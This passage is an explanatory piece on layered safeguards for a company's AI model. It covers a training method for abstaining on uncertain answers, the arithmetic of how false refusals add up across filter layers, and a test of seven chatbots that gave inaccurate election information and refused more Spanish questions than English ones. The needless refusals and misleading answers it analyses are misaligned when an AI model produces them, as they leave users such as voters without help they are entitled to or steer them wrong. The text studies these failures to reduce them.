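2. A stronger model writes a second question that probes the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
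3. The model answers the second question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, now with the second question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Some of these examples contain false answers, which the model might learn as facts. The researchers therefore exclude those answers from the training objective, and in one version they also exclude everything before them. The false answers remain in the context, and the model learns to treat them as doubtful.

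They compared VeriFY with two alternatives. Refusal training teaches a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency leaves the model unchanged and abstains when repeated answers disagree. The first two columns below give shares of all questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the last is calculated from them:

| | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost per wrong answer prevented |
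|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, unchanged | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 0.84 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 0.28 |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 79.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 70.2% | 9.5% | 1.83 |
| Self-consistency | 58.4% | 2.1% | 1.69 |
| VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 0.80 |

VeriFY lost the fewest correct answers for each error it prevented. Altinisik and colleagues report that it reduced hallucinations by 9.7 to 53.3 percent across their experiments, while recall, the share of answerable questions that the model still answers, fell by 0.4 to 5.7 percent. With Llama, however, self-consistency left far fewer errors than VeriFY, and it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

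The learned habit carries over only partly to other questions. On HotpotQA, which the models had not trained on, 54 percent of the answers Gemma 2 9B gave were correct, up from 44 percent, so almost half were still wrong. The training examples also don't transfer well between model families. Gemma 2 9B abstained on only 1.5 percent of the TriviaQA questions after training on examples made with a Qwen model.

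After training, VeriFY needs no second model or repeated requests, but the model must write out its check before it answers. The recruiting company could not add VeriFY to a model it rents. The study also does not test VeriFY together with a rule or an outside check. A gate that looks for disagreement between repeated answers would probably overlap with VeriFY a good deal, since both miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

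### How false refusals add up

If n layers each wrongly block a share f of harmless answers, and these errors are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If three layers each wrongly block 3 percent of harmless letters, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7 percent. For 5,000 harmless letters, that is about 440 needless refusals, compared with 150 for one layer. Five layers would block 14 percent. To keep the total for three layers at 3 percent, the company would have to limit each to about 1 percent, and each would then miss more harmful letters.

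Independence between the layers therefore lowers the joint miss rate but raises the number of false refusals. If all three layers wrongly blocked the same harmless letters, the total would stay at 3 percent. Ideally, the layers would miss different insults but wrongly block the same letters, which is hard to arrange on purpose.

A company can also change how many layers must flag an answer before the software blocks it. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors:

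| | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 3% |
| Three layers, any one can block | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Three layers, two must agree | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Three layers, all must agree | 27.1% | 0.003% |

Requiring two flags reduces both kinds of error compared with a single layer. Real layers make some of the same errors, so the actual improvement would be smaller. The method also works only for layers that check for the same harm. A toxicity filter is not designed to detect an invented forklift licence, so if the company also required a flag from it, the groundedness check could never stop a bad summary by itself.

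### Delay and expense

When layers run one after another, their delays add up. If the assistant writes a letter in 2 seconds and three checks take 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, the letter is ready after 5.5 seconds, or after 4 if the checks run at the same time. That delay matters little for a letter. In a chat, where users expect to watch the answer appear, a check on the complete text also leaves the screen blank until the model has finished.

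Each extra request to a model also costs money. Hintsanen estimates that the combined system makes about 22 requests per question, so 5,000 letters would take about 110,000 requests. The steps in the paper's breakdown add up to only seven, so the true figure may be lower. Hintsanen considers the expense justified in medicine, law and finance but not in casual conversation.

A company can save money by running the expensive check on only some of the letters. If an LLM judge checks only the letters that a cheap filter has flagged, it has little to read and can reduce needless refusals by releasing letters flagged by mistake. But it can't catch insults that the filter missed, and it may release some that the filter caught. If the judge instead checks the letters that passed the filter, it can catch missed insults, but it has to read almost everything and adds false refusals of its own. Two companies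 with the same two layers can therefore get quite different results, depending on which letters the judge checks.

### Seven chatbots before an election

Most published tests of safeguards take place in a laboratory, but before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products that voters were using, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. It took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people really ask. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people also took such questions to chatbots, with more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day being about elections or voting.

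Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. The testers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated, compared with about one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

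The companies had added safeguards for these questions. In a test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT drew on registration rules, deadlines and polling places compiled by Democracy Works, which works with election officials. OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that this source was live across the US. Some of the October answers may have been given before then, so ChatGPT's error rate doesn't measure the source's effect.

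If Claude searched 92 percent of the time in the nonprofit's test, as in Anthropic's figures, failure to search could explain at most 8 wrong answers in 100, far fewer than one in three. So either Claude searched much less often in that test, or searching didn't prevent most of the errors. The second is quite possible, because an outdated web page can support an outdated answer. Across all seven products, the testers counted about ten citations per answer.

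The testers also found that 14 percent of the English responses and 32 percent of the Spanish responses to the same voting questions were refusals, error messages or missing answers. Gardner doesn't count these separately, so safeguards may have caused only some of them. But a product tuned to decline less often in English could still refuse many Spanish speakers.

To find out why Claude made so many errors, someone would have to ask it the same questions again and record when it searched. The recruiting company has reason to check which safeguards are active in its own assistant, because it rents only a model. A public chatbot's safeguards, such as ChatGPT's link to Democracy Works, may not come with the model.
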